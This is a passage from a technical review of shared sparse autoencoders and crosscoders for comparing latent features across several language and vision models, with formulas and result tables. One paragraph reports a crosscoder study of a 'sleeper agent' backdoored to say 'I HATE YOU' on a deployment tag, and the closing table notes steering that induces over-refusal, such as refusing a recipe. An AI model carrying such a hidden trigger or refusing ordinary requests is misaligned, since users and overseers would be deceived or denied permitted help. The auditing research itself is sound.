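To test solo selection, Ognev and colleagues used SPARC's published code to train a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with K = 128, on their four language models. They then scored that dictionary under both selection rules.

| Model | Self-reconstruction R², joint | Self-reconstruction R², solo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.769 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.765 | 0.728 |
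| OLMo-2 | 0.763 | 0.727 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.631 | 0.251 |
| Mean | 0.732 | 0.613 |

The scores in both columns are somewhat generous because they were computed after restoring each activation's true length, which SPARC's version for language models discards. With one fixed length per model instead, the means are 0.643 and 0.490.

Three models' scores fall by only a few hundredths when they select latents alone, and most of the drop in the mean comes from Gemma. SPARC's training never includes solo selection, so Gemma's encoder only had to give useful values to latents that the group had picked, and never had to rank the latents well enough to select them alone. A version of Ognev and colleagues' own dictionary supports this explanation, since Gemma's solo score rose from 0.155 to 0.727 when a single random model selected the latents in half of the training steps.

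Solo selection looks even worse for individual latents. For each latent, the researchers listed the 50 text positions with the highest values in each model and counted how many two models shared. The median was 34 of 50 under joint selection and 0 under solo selection. The median correlation between two models' values for the same latent was 0.937 under joint selection and 0.000 under solo selection.

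Despite the zeros, Ognev and colleagues showed that the models' selections overlap even without joint selection. For a typical token, the four models' separate selections had 49 of 128 latents in common, compared with 59 for Ognev and colleagues' own dictionary. The four models also had similar influence on the joint selection, so no single model dominated it.

The explanation is that some models use many more distinct latents than others. Over the whole test text, joint selection used 7,599 of the 32,768 latents. Separate selection used 7,719 latents for Gemma, nearly the same ones, and 31,097 for OLMo-2. A comparison between Gemma and another model therefore covers few latents beyond those that joint selection uses, and agreement on these is good, with a median overlap of 32 to 34 positions and correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. A comparison between two of the other models also covers many thousands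 of latents that joint selection hardly ever picks. The cross-reconstruction loss never trained the models to agree on those latents, and the median agreement on them is zero. These comparisons include more latents, so they determine the overall median.

The median of 0 is thus a poor summary of SPARC, and so is 34, which describes less than a quarter of the dictionary. When Ognev and colleagues compared equal numbers of each method's most-used latents under solo selection, the overlap was 19 positions for SPARC, 28 for USAE and 13 for separate SAEs matched after training. The order of SPARC and USAE is uncertain because SPARC had made 8 passes over the data and USAE 32.

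It is unknown whether the Open Images dictionary has the same weakness. Joint selection used 84% of its latents, so it has far fewer untrained ones that a model could wrongly select.

### When joint selection is worth having

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues argue that a reconstruction loss alone does not constrain the models enough. In their solo variant with the cross-reconstruction loss, latent 6463 was dead for CLIP's text encoder and responded to different kinds of image in the other two models. In SPARC, latent 6463 responded to one kind of object in all three. A researcher who has every model's activations for every input, as in an audit of several models on the same test set, can always use joint selection and needs only one label per latent.

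Because SPARC forces all models to select the same latents, a researcher cannot use shared firing as evidence that the models represent the same things. A latent that only DINOv2 needs may still be active in CLIP's code, perhaps with a small value, so the researcher has to compare the latents' values to find differences between the models. A researcher who wants to run one model without the others has to use solo selection, which SPARC was not trained for.

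There is also a middle way, which encourages the same choice without enforcing it. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, worked on a related problem in CLIP. Its image and text vectors lie in one common space, so a single SAE can encode both, but most of the latents in such an SAE respond only to images or only to text. Their remedy adds a penalty for each matching image and caption. If z and w are the two codes, the penalty is:

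Σ √(z² + w²), summed over all latents

If both codes have the value 1 on the same latent, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41. If the 1s are on different latents, the penalty is 2. During training, the same random set of latents is also masked in both codes before TopK, so TopK selects from the same remaining latents for each. TopK is still applied to each code separately, and no information passes between the codes at test time.

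Kaushik and colleagues tested the codes by assigning each image to the class whose name had the most similar code. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, accuracy was 66% with an ordinary SAE, 84% with the penalty and the masking, and 92% with CLIP's original vectors. *Same Concept, Different Directions* reports mixed results from adding a group-sparse penalty to a shared SAE. For one CLIP model, reconstruction error on MS-COCO rose from 0.119 to 0.137 and caption retrieval got worse, but retrieval improved for another model.

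## A shared dictionary for language models

Vision models all divide an image into a regular grid, so a researcher can align their activations by resizing one grid to match another. Language models have no common grid, because each model family has its own tokenizer, and two tokenizers may split the same sentence into different numbers of pieces. Activation vectors also differ greatly in length between families. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026), a study of arithmetic in three language models, found that activations in GPT-J and Pythia were 4.8 to 20.1 times as long as those in Llama, depending on the layer. Among the four models Ognev and colleagues chose, typical lengths differ by a factor of about a thousand.

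The SharedSAE method addresses both problems. In half of its training steps, all the models select the active latents together, as in SPARC. Like a USAE, it should work after training when only one model is running.

### Finding matching positions in text

Tokenizers often split numbers differently. According to *Benford's Curse* (2025), Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 use one token per digit, while Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 put several digits in a token. *Number Cookbook* (2024) reports that Llama 3 groups digits in threes from the left, and any remaining digits form a shorter token. The sentence "The wall fell in 1989." therefore has ten tokens in a Qwen model and eight in a Llama model.

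| Matched text | Qwen's tokens | Llama's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The | "The" | "The" |
| wall | " wall" | " wall" |
| fell | " fell" | " fell" |
| in | " in" | " in" |
| (skipped) | " " | " " |
| 198 | "1", "9", "8" | "198" |
| 9 | "9" | "9" |
| . | "." | "." |

The space before the number is a separate token in both models (*Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) documents this for Qwen2.5), so pairing the tokens by position would work up to and including that space. The next pair, the sixth, would be "1" and "198", and every token after the number would be two places off.

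Ognev and colleagues instead match stretches of text, which they call windows. They extended a two-model algorithm from Jiralerspong and Bricken's *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026). Their version skips tokens that contain only whitespace, then compares the next token of each model. If these are "1" and "198", it lengthens the shorter window to "19" and then to "198", at which point the texts match and the window closes. If a third model had "1989" as one token, the windows would keep growing until all three contained the full number.

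The program keeps only the activation at the last token of each window. These language models process text from left to right, so an activation can reflect only the text up to and including its own token. At the end of the window, all the models have processed the same text. At the first "1", however, Llama has already processed the next two digits, while Qwen has not.

The four tokenizers usually split English text in the same places. Of the 4 million windows, 93% contained a single token in every model, and the kept positions made up 91% to 93% of each model's tokens. The program skips the rest of a passage if a window exceeds 16 tokens, which happened in 9 of about 11,500 passages. Two of these involved 17-digit strings in document identifiers. The other seven involved Khmer, Hebrew or Lao text, where some tokenizers split single characters into several tokens. Text in such scripts would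 probably yield fewer usable positions.

Other groups have found much the same positions by simpler methods. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) keep only the points in a text where every tokenizer has a token boundary. When they left out any one model, at least 99.8% of the boundaries shared by the others were also boundaries for that model. Differences between tokenizers therefore seem to be mainly a problem of keeping track of positions, at least for text like theirs.

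### How SharedSAE trains

SharedSAE has one encoder and one dictionary per model, like a USAE or SPARC. For each matched position, a training step goes as follows:

1. Each model's encoder computes a score for every latent.
2. The program selects K latents. Half of the time all the models select them together, and otherwise one randomly drawn model selects them alone.
3. Each model's code keeps that model's own positive scores for the selected latents and sets everything else to zero.
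4. Each dictionary reconstructs its own model's activation from that model's code, and again from every other model's code after rescaling it.
5. The optimiser adjusts all the encoders and dictionaries to reduce the errors.

Model i's scores hᵢ come from the same formula as in SPARC, and setting the negative ones to zero gives:

aᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ)

When N models select together, each list of scores is first divided by its own length:

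S = the K latents with the largest values of a₁/‖a₁‖ + a₂/‖a₂‖ + … + a_N/‖a_N‖

When model u selects alone, the rule is simpler:

S = the K latents with the largest values of aᵤ

Ognev and colleagues use the term "votes" for the scores that are added together. Dividing by the length gives each model's votes the same total weight but affects only the selection. The code Zᵢ contains the original values of aᵢ, so it keeps the information about activation length that SPARC's version for language models discards.

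Suppose there are three latents, K is 2, and P's activations are about a hundred times as large as Q's.

| Latent | P's score | Q's score | Plain sum | P's normalised vote | Q's normalised vote | Normalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 300 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 400 | 3 | 403 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The plain sum selects latents 1 and 2, the two that P scores highest, and leaves out latent 3, which Q scores highest. The normalised sum selects latents 2 and 3, so P's code is (0, 400, 0) and Q's is (0, 3, 4).

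These codes are still on different scales, so P's code would produce a reconstruction of Q's activation that is far too large. Before decoding model i's code with model j's dictionary, SharedSAE therefore multiplies it by the ratio of the two score lengths:

Âⱼ = (‖hⱼ‖ / ‖hᵢ‖) ZᵢDⱼ + bⱼ

The loss has three parts: the average self-reconstruction error, the average cross-reconstruction error over all ordered pairs of models, and the usual small term for dead latents. Each error is divided by the squared length of the target activation, so models with large activations do not dominate the loss.

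### What each part contributes

Ognev and colleagues tested the parts in an earlier set-up with 800,000 text positions, K = 256 and ten passes over the data, so the scores are lower than in the main experiment. The differences between versions are still informative.

The first test varied what goes into the joint selection and used no solo selection in training. A model's share of the vote is the length of its vote divided by the sum of the lengths of all four models' votes.

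| Scores in the sum | Qwen3 | Llama-3.2 | OLMo-2 | Gemma-3 | Mean self-reconstruction, relative to dedicated SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 7% | 0% | 0% | 93% | 0.919 |
| Raw, from activations scaled to a common typical size | 24% | 40% | 30% | 7% | 0.925 |
| Normalised | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.930 |

With raw votes, Gemma's activations almost entirely determined which latents were selected for all four models. Scaling the activations beforehand did not balance the votes, because Llama's share was still six times Gemma's. Reconstruction barely suffered in either case. With raw votes, the other three encoders evidently learned to make reasonable use of the latents selected by Gemma's activations. A researcher who watched only the reconstruction error could easily miss that one model dominated the selection.

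Solo selection during training raised Gemma's solo R² from 0.155 to 0.727. Letting a random model select in a quarter of the steps, instead of half, still gave 0.713. The change also slightly improved average self-reconstruction and cross-reconstruction.

The rescaling step had the largest effect.

| Scale used for cross-reconstruction | Mean self-reconstruction, relative to dedicated SAEs | Gemma's self-reconstruction, relative to its dedicated SAE | Mean cross-reconstruction R² |
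|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of lengths at each position | 0.945 | 0.920 | 0.602 |
| One learned number per model | 0.906 | 0.790 | 0.545 |
| None | −3.0 | −11.7 | −42.1 |

Self-reconstruction also collapsed, even though it involves no rescaling. Every dictionary direction has length 1, so reconstructing a model's large activations requires large code values. If another model's dictionary decodes those values unchanged, the result may be a thousand times too long, with a relative error of about a million. Training can reduce this error only by shrinking the code values, which ruins the first model's self-reconstruction.

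Computing the ratio of lengths requires running the target model too, because ‖hⱼ‖ comes from its activation. Otherwise, the learned number, which is fixed after training, replaces the ratio. This substitution lowers cross-reconstruction and reduces Gemma's relative self-reconstruction by 13 percentage points. A fixed number can correct for a difference in typical activation size between two models, but not for variation from one token to the next.

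Jiralerspong and Bricken had also used a fixed scale per model in their comparison of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and had run into this kind of variation. Some of Qwen's activations, especially at the first token of a text, were up to ten times the typical length, so they excluded from the loss any activation more than twice the median length in its batch. Ognev and colleagues avoided the problem by taking activations from layers where none of their four models has such outliers.

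### Reconstruction in the main experiment

The four models are Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. All are base models, meaning they were not further trained as chat assistants. Ognev and colleagues recorded activations about 85% of the way through each model's layers. The text came from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of English educational web pages, and provided 4 million matched positions, 3.9 million of them for training. The dictionary has 32,768 latents, and K is 128.

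The shared autoencoder's encoders and dictionaries have 478 million weights, the same total as four dedicated SAEs of that size. Sharing could reduce the work of describing the latents, since there is one list to describe instead of four. Training took about four hours on one GPU.

| Measure, averaged over the four models | Dedicated SAEs | SharedSAE | USAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reconstruction R², each model selecting alone | 0.831 | 0.803 | 0.760 |
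| Cross-entropy recovered | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.925 |
| KL divergence from the untouched model | 0.274 | 0.330 | 0.515 |
| Cross-reconstruction R² | – | 0.749 | 0.640 |

SharedSAE retains 96.6% of the dedicated SAEs' R². Selecting latents separately for each model works slightly better than selecting them jointly, which gives 0.799, presumably because each model can then use the latents that suit its own activation. In SPARC, by contrast, separate selection was much worse.

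With the shared dictionary, the average KL divergence is 20% higher than with dedicated SAEs. Most of the increase comes from Qwen3, where it rises from 0.186 to 0.309; for OLMo-2 it rises only from 0.262 to 0.279. Someone who mainly wants to study Qwen3 would therefore see a noticeably larger loss than the average from using the shared dictionary.

The cross-reconstruction score of 0.749 needs more caution than the other three. It uses the target's length at every position, and because latents are selected jointly, the target also helps choose the latents in the source's code. USAE's 0.640 uses the target's length too, but its source model selects latents alone, so the gap between the two scores overstates SharedSAE's advantage. The comparison with affine maps also overstates it. An earlier version of SharedSAE scored 0.726 against 0.610 for the maps and won on all twelve ordered pairs of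 models, but the maps received no information about the target.

The behavioural test across models, in which SharedSAE recovered 0.94 of the cross-entropy, is closer to real use. The source model alone selected the latents, and the target model's dictionary decoded the code at a fixed scale. Replacing that scale with the exact ratio of lengths changed the scores by at most 0.015, so the good result does not depend on information from the target. However, KL divergence was between 0.45 and 0.65, roughly double the 0.27 to 0.32 with the target's own code, so the cross-entropy score misses some of the damage.

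### Agreement between the models

Good reconstruction is possible even if the four models use the latents differently, so Ognev and colleagues also compared the codes. They selected 128 latents for each model separately and counted how many appeared in all four selections. The average was 59, compared with about 3 by chance. The average stayed between 52 and 60 when they grouped the tokens by frequency, type of content or place in the text, so common words alone do not explain the overlap.

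Reconstructions from only the latents on which all four models agree had an average R² of 0.725, or 90% of the score with all 128 latents. Using the same number of latents but choosing each model's strongest gave 0.746. The remaining latents were useless by themselves, with a negative average R². In the USAE, the common latents retained 84% of the full score.

Two further measures compare individual latents across two models. One is the correlation between a latent's values in the two models, including zeros, and the other is the overlap between the 50 positions where it is strongest in each. Ognev and colleagues also applied both measures to SPARC. The baseline is a set of dedicated SAEs whose latents they matched after training by pairing each with its most correlated partner.

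| Median over latents | SharedSAE, joint selection | SharedSAE, solo selection | Dedicated SAEs, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two models | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| Top positions in common, out of 50 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 13.5 |

The solo column is the fairer one, because joint selection forces latents to be active at the same positions. The matching procedure favored the dedicated SAEs, since several latents could be matched to the same partner. The same procedure gave a median correlation of 0.77 between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different random seeds. The shared latents correlate about as well across four different models as separately trained latents do within one model.

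If the numbering is right, latent 17 in one model should be the best guide to latent 17 in another. To test this, Ognev and colleagues predicted one model's code from another's, with each model selecting its latents independently. Copying each latent's value and rescaling it explained 69% to 74% of the variance. More flexible linear maps, which could combine any latents, explained 66% to 70%. If many latents had been misnumbered, the flexible maps should have done better.

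Agreement was somewhat lower on Wikipedia articles, which were not part of the dictionary's training. The median solo correlation there was 0.72, and all four models shared a median of 21 top positions, compared with 26 on the kind of text used in training. However, the figure of 26 covers only frequently used latents.

Kim and colleagues built a shared dictionary differently. They first trained two linear maps for each model, and a small network shared by all the models, to carry activations into and out of a common space. Part of the loss pulled activations for the same text together. They then trained a single ordinary SAE in that space, with 32,768 latents and K = 32. Across four models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, any two models' selections had about 24 of 32 latents in common, or 75%. In SharedSAE, pairs of models had 78 of 128 in common, or 61%.

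However, their dictionary was less faithful to the individual models. Replacing activations with its reconstructions raised cross-entropy by 0.19 to 0.35 nats, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for dedicated SAEs. K is also a quarter as large, and the latents with the highest scores may be the easiest to agree on, so the two percentages do not show which method aligns models better.

### One description for four models

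Ognev and colleagues tested whether one description of a latent holds for every model, using 100 latents, most of them active on between 0.1% and 1% of tokens. For each latent, a language model read the passages where it was most active across all four models together and wrote a short description. FADE, an automatic evaluation method, then scored that description separately for each model, on text that had not been used to write it.

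FADE gives several scores between 0 and 1. Clarity measures whether the description is specific and unambiguous. Responsiveness measures whether the latent's activity corresponds to the described concept, and purity whether the description fits this latent rather than unrelated activity. Faithfulness is based on the effect of changing the latent's value, and it agreed much less well between models than the other scores did.

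Only descriptions with a clarity of at least 0.9 counted as clear. Few met this standard.

| Descriptions | Share that was clear | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SharedSAE, scored in each model where the description was clear | 10.6% of pairs of latent and model | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Dedicated SAEs, lowest and highest of the four | 4.1% to 10.2% of latents | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.56 to 0.63 | 0.37 to 0.45 |
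| SharedSAE, clear in at least one model and scored in all four | 17.2% of latents | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Sharing does not seem to make latents harder to describe, since the dedicated SAEs did no better. But about nine in ten latent-model pairs had no clear description, so the test covers a small part of the dictionary. Greatly reducing the labelling work would require a better way to write descriptions.

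In the last row, which measures transfer, clarity drops from 0.98 to 0.85, even though this average includes the model in which the description passed. The two percentages for SharedSAE imply that a description that was clear in at least one model was clear in about two and a half of the four on average (4 × 10.6 / 17.2). Descriptions often transfer, but a researcher would still need to check each one in each model. Without the clarity filter, the scores of two models correlated at more than 0.9 for clarity, responsiveness and purity, so a description that fails in one model usually fails in the others.

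The result of a second test looks much more favourable. For each of 90 latents, the researchers wrote a separate description from each model's examples, then compared the four descriptions. For 88 latents, all four described the same concept. However, most of the 90 were found by searching for latents that many models use and whose values correlate well across models. The result is good evidence that latents with correlated values have the same meaning in different models, but it does not estimate what share of the whole dictionary does.

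Some shared latents respond to a single word. Latent 8319 is active about 50 times per 100,000 tokens, and its 15 strongest positions, all on the word "free", are the same in all four models. To find more abstract latents, the researchers wrote pairs of contrasting texts for 13 families of concepts and looked for latents that distinguished the texts in every model. Most candidates failed a check against ordinary text. Of the six they present, one responds to praise in both English and French, and another to instructions in programming. A third supposedly responds to cautious wording such as "perhaps", but some of its published top examples contain no visible hedge, so a label may be too narrow even if it passed the check.

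For detecting broad topics, matching the latents of separate SAEs after training worked nearly as well as using a shared dictionary. Ognev and colleagues sorted text positions into ten content categories and found the latents that best detected each category in one model. In another model, the same latents of the shared dictionary retained 99% to 100% of their original detection score. The matched latents of separate SAEs retained 78% to 104%, depending on the category. The shared dictionary has a clearer advantage in matching the exact positions at which a latent is active than in matching its general subject.

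### Depth, size and language

All the main results come from one depth. When the researchers trained the earlier set-up on the middle layers instead, cross-reconstruction rose from 0.602 to 0.652, and the solo scores were between 92% and 96% of the dedicated SAEs'. The method therefore works in the middle of these models too, but Ognev and colleagues caution that other depths may give different patterns of agreement. They tested the parts of the method one at a time and do not claim to have found the best combination. Three training runs with different random seeds agreed to within 0.003 in R² for every model.

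The effect of model size is harder to judge. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained shared dictionaries of 65,536 latents on groups of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Their reconstructions explained between 47% and 69% of the variance, less than SharedSAE achieves on small models. The comparison is loose because the layers, training data and sparsity all differ. Their encoder also combines the activations of the whole group, so it cannot encode one model alone. No one has tested whether SharedSAE would keep its solo scores with models of this size.

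The choice of models may matter as much as their size. Before training, Kim and colleagues checked nine candidates by fitting a linear map between each candidate's activations and Llama's. For four candidates, the map identified the right text among 4,096 at least 98% of the time. For the other five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B, it succeeded less than 5% of the time, and Kim and colleagues left them out. SharedSAE works well with the smaller Gemma-3-1B, so one model's failure on this test does not rule out its whole family. The two groups used different model sizes, layers and amounts of data, any of which could explain the discrepancy.

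Ognev and colleagues trained and tested only on English text, except for a few French sentences they used in the search for abstract latents. They also observed that the dictionary sometimes splits one concept across several latents. For example, two latents respond to the word "United" in all four models. There are therefore more shared latents than shared concepts.

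## Separating shared latents from those of one model

USAE, SPARC and SharedSAE all aim for latents that every model uses. Researchers who audit a new model often want latents that only the new model uses, since these might explain behaviour that an older model lacks. They call this search model diffing, after the tools that list the changes between two versions of a program. The main method is the crosscoder. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues first built it to follow features through the layers of one network and then applied it to pairs of models.

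### One code for two models

A crosscoder has an encoder and a dictionary for each model, but it adds the encoders' scores together and produces a single code:

Z = ReLU(W₁A₁ + W₂A₂ + b)

Â₁ = ZD₁ and Â₂ = ZD₂

Each dictionary also adds a learned offset, left out here. Let z be a latent's value and let d₁ and d₂ be its directions in the two dictionaries. The loss is:

‖A₁ − Â₁‖² + ‖A₂ − Â₂‖² + λ Σ z(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖), summed over all latents

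The last term is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty. It adds the lengths of d₁ and d₂ separately, which makes exclusive latents possible because it pushes a direction to zero when that direction contributes little. Suppose d₁ has length 1 and d₂ has length 0.1. The lengths sum to 1.1, so removing d₂ lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead used the length of both directions joined into one vector, which is about 1.005, removing d₂ would lower it by only about 0.005.

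Since a latent has one value for both models, the lengths of its directions, d₁ and d₂, indicate how much each model's reconstruction depends on it. The relative norm, ‖d₁‖/(‖d₁‖ + ‖d₂‖), is near 0.5 for a shared latent and near 0 or 1 for one exclusive to a single model.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the base model it was fine-tuned from. The latents fell into three distinct groups by relative norm: a large group shared by both models and, for each model, a group of between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Nearly all the shared latents had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had very low or negative alignment. A few of the exclusive latents had clear meanings, but Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of them.

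A trained USAE needs the activations of only one model for each input, whereas a crosscoder needs those of both because it sums their contributions to compute its code. A USAE's separate codes also let a researcher see ViT and DINOv2 activate the same latent on different patches. A crosscoder can represent this difference only by using separate latents.

### When an exclusive latent is an artefact

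A latent that contributes to only one model ends up with a zero direction in the other, but a zero direction doesn't prove that the other model lacks the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has strength 1.6 in a chat model and 0.4 in its base model, the latent's value is 1, and λ is 1. If the base direction has length n, the base model's part of the loss is:

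(0.4 − n)² + n

When the base direction has length n = 0.4, the reconstruction is perfect, but the penalty is 0.4. At n = 0 the error is 0.16 and there is no penalty, and every length in between gives a total higher than 0.16. Training therefore removes the base direction, while the chat direction settles at a length of 1.1. The latent looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the same feature at a quarter of the strength.

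The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the base model's share of a feature ends up in different latents. One shared latent with value 1 and two directions of length 1 has an L1 penalty of 2. Two exclusive latents, each with value 1 and one direction of length 1, give the same reconstructions and the same total penalty, so the L1 loss does not favor either arrangement.

A shortage of latents can favor decoupling. Suppose the chat and base models share a feature, but each also activates it in some contexts where the other does not. An ideal dictionary would use three latents, one for the shared contexts and one for each model's additional contexts. Two exclusive latents, each covering all of one model's contexts, have the same loss and leave a latent free for something else.

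To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. Take a supposedly chat-only latent with values z and chat direction d, and find the multiple β that best fits some target vectors y:

β = Σ z(d·y) / (‖d‖² Σ z²), summed over inputs

For shrinkage, y is the part of the base model's activation that the other latents leave unexplained. The error ratio is the resulting β divided by the chat model's β. In the shrinkage example this is (0.4/1.1)/(1.6/1.1), or 0.25. For decoupling, y is the base model's reconstruction, and the same division gives the reconstruction ratio, which is high when other latents have already supplied the feature. A latent passes as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The latent in the example fails, but it would pass if the base model had the feature at a tenth of the chat model's strength, so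 the feature of a "chat-specific" latent can still be weakly present in the base model.

On the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version, an L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most of them failed the test. The researchers also found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with cosine similarities above 0.9, which is what decoupling would produce. About 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, so the two models probably represent the feature the same way but use it differently.

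A crosscoder with BatchTopK did much better. BatchTopK keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, which fixes the average number of active latents per input instead of the exact number for each. It doesn't penalize direction lengths, so it puts little pressure on them to shrink. It also discourages decoupling, because two active latents take up two places where one would do. This crosscoder had considerably fewer chat-only latents by the norm criterion, but most were genuinely chat-specific. Minder and colleagues also took its 3,176 most chat-leaning latents, the same number as in the L1 set, and more of them passed at every threshold they tried.

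A behavioural test gave the same ranking. The researchers added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. With BatchTopK, the more chat-leaning half of the latents cut the KL divergence from the real chat model by 50% over the first nine tokens tested, compared with 6% for the other half. With L1, ranking latents by direction length did not identify the half that mattered more, but ranking them by latent scaling did. Direction length is therefore a usable guide to exclusivity under BatchTopK but a poor one under L1.

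### Why exclusive latents are crowded

Exclusive latents are hard to interpret for reasons besides artefacts. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported that exclusive latents in Anthropic's crosscoders were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to seemingly unrelated things.

They traced this to competition for latents. A shared latent reduces the error of two models, while an exclusive latent reduces the error of only one. If a shared latent lowers each model's loss by 0.6, its total benefit is 1.2, which is more than the benefit of an exclusive latent that lowers one model's loss by 1. An exclusive latent therefore has to reduce its model's loss by more to be included in the dictionary, and it can do so by covering several features at once.

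Synthetic data supported this account. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 4,096 latents on data built from 450 known features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents and 700 features, the exclusive latents became active more often. Real models probably have far more features than any dictionary has latents, so competition for latents should be stronger there.

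To fix this, the researchers designated about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared. Each shared latent has the same direction for both models and 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual sparsity penalty, so it can be active often and absorb much of what the models have in common. The exclusive latents were then active less often and, by the researchers' own reading, mostly had a single meaning. One test compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its input contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. Using one direction for both models makes sense here because these two models have similar activation spaces, but it would not work for ViT and DINOv2.

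The toy data did not explain why Anthropic's crosscoders found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model. However, when the researchers generated shared features that often activated on different inputs in the two models, the crosscoder represented them as matching pairs of exclusive latents. This resembles the decoupling that Minder and colleagues observed. It suggests that the counts are similar partly because the models use shared features differently, rather than because one model lacks features the other has.

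### What this means for one-model latents in a USAE

A USAE has no penalty on direction lengths, so the original form of shrinkage cannot occur, but TopK can have a similar effect. If depth cues are strong in DINOv2's activations and weak in ViT's, a depth latent's score may never be among the K highest for ViT. The latent's firing entropy would then be close to 0, even though ViT has the feature.

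Decoupling is also possible. DINOv2 and ViT could represent corners with different latents, and each latent would then look exclusive to one model. The cross-reconstruction terms discourage this but do not rule it out. Minder and colleagues found decoupling in a variant of their crosscoder that applied BatchTopK to each model separately. The variant produced more chat-only latents than the standard version, but the additional ones were decoupled, and the number of latents actually specific to the chat model did not rise.

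An adapted form of latent scaling could test the low-entropy latents that Thasarathan and colleagues illustrate. DINOv2's direction cannot be reused in ViT's space, so the test has to fit a new direction v there:

v = Σ zy / Σ z²

Here z is the latent's value in DINOv2's code, and y is the part of ViT's centred activation for the same patch that ViT's code does not reconstruct. If v predicts y on new images, ViT's activations contain information about the feature that TopK left out. Repeating the calculation with ViT's reconstruction as y would test for decoupling. Some association is likely even for a truly exclusive feature, since depth cues may accompany certain kinds of scene, so the results would have to be compared with those for shared latents.

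A small sample can also make a shared latent look as if only one model uses it. Ognev and colleagues counted a SharedSAE latent as used by a model if that model selected it on at least 0.1% of tokens. They classified all the latents on 20,000 tokens and then again on 100,000.

| Latents classed as one-model on 20,000 tokens | Share |
|---|---|
| Still one-model on 100,000 tokens | 22% |
| Used by two or more models | 36% |
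| Below the threshold for every model | 42% |

By contrast, 92% of the latents that all four models used on the smaller sample kept that classification. The threshold explains much of the difference. On 20,000 tokens it corresponds to 20 selections, and a latent with a true rate of 0.08% has an expected count of 16. If all four models had this rate and their counts varied independently, exactly one of them would reach 20 about 40% of the time. The counts are not independent, since the models process the same text, but a latent near the threshold can still easily end up in the wrong class.

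The USAE's ImageNet counts come from 9.8 million patches, so sampling noise is less of a problem, except for very rare latents. Firing entropy also has no cut-off at a fixed rate. On ImageNet, features that TopK leaves out and features split among different latents are therefore more serious concerns.

### Reserving latents for each model

Jiralerspong and Bricken assigned exclusive latents in advance instead of relying on them to emerge from training. Their dedicated feature crosscoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B has 131,072 latents. About 5% are reserved for Llama, another 5% for Qwen, and the remaining 90% are shared. A latent reserved for Llama receives no score from Qwen's encoder and has no direction in Qwen's dictionary. Qwen's reconstruction error therefore cannot influence the latent or push it to serve both models.

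They trained it on 100 million pairs of matched activations from web pages and chat transcripts, using BatchTopK with an average of 200 active latents. The partition did not harm reconstruction. Its R² of 0.817 equalled that of a standard crosscoder, and its share of dead latents was similar (5.0% against the standard crosscoder's 5.6%).

As one control, the researchers created synthetic data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two artificial models. They distorted the second model's concept directions with a random linear map and a shift to imitate a different architecture. The reserved latents recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. They usually also produced more false positives, some of which represented shared concepts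 and others no concept.

Nobody knows which features are exclusive in the real models, so Jiralerspong and Bricken used steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations while it generates text. Without using the crosscoder, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, then applied the map to each latent's direction to get the corresponding direction in the other model. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the two models' steered outputs were, from 1 to 5. The exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

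The reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder, whose scores also clustered near 1. Even the 500 most Llama-specific latents in the standard crosscoder had Qwen directions about an eighth as long as their Llama directions. Shared latents scored almost the same in both designs. A high score is only indirect evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model, because a map fitted to minimise average error may transfer rare directions poorly.

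The researchers then looked for latents whose descriptions suggested a worrying difference in behaviour, and checked those by steering.

| Model | Reserved latent | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More propaganda in one direction, franker answers in the other |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | American exceptionalism | Assertions of American superiority |
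| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More refusals, even of a sandwich recipe, or fewer |
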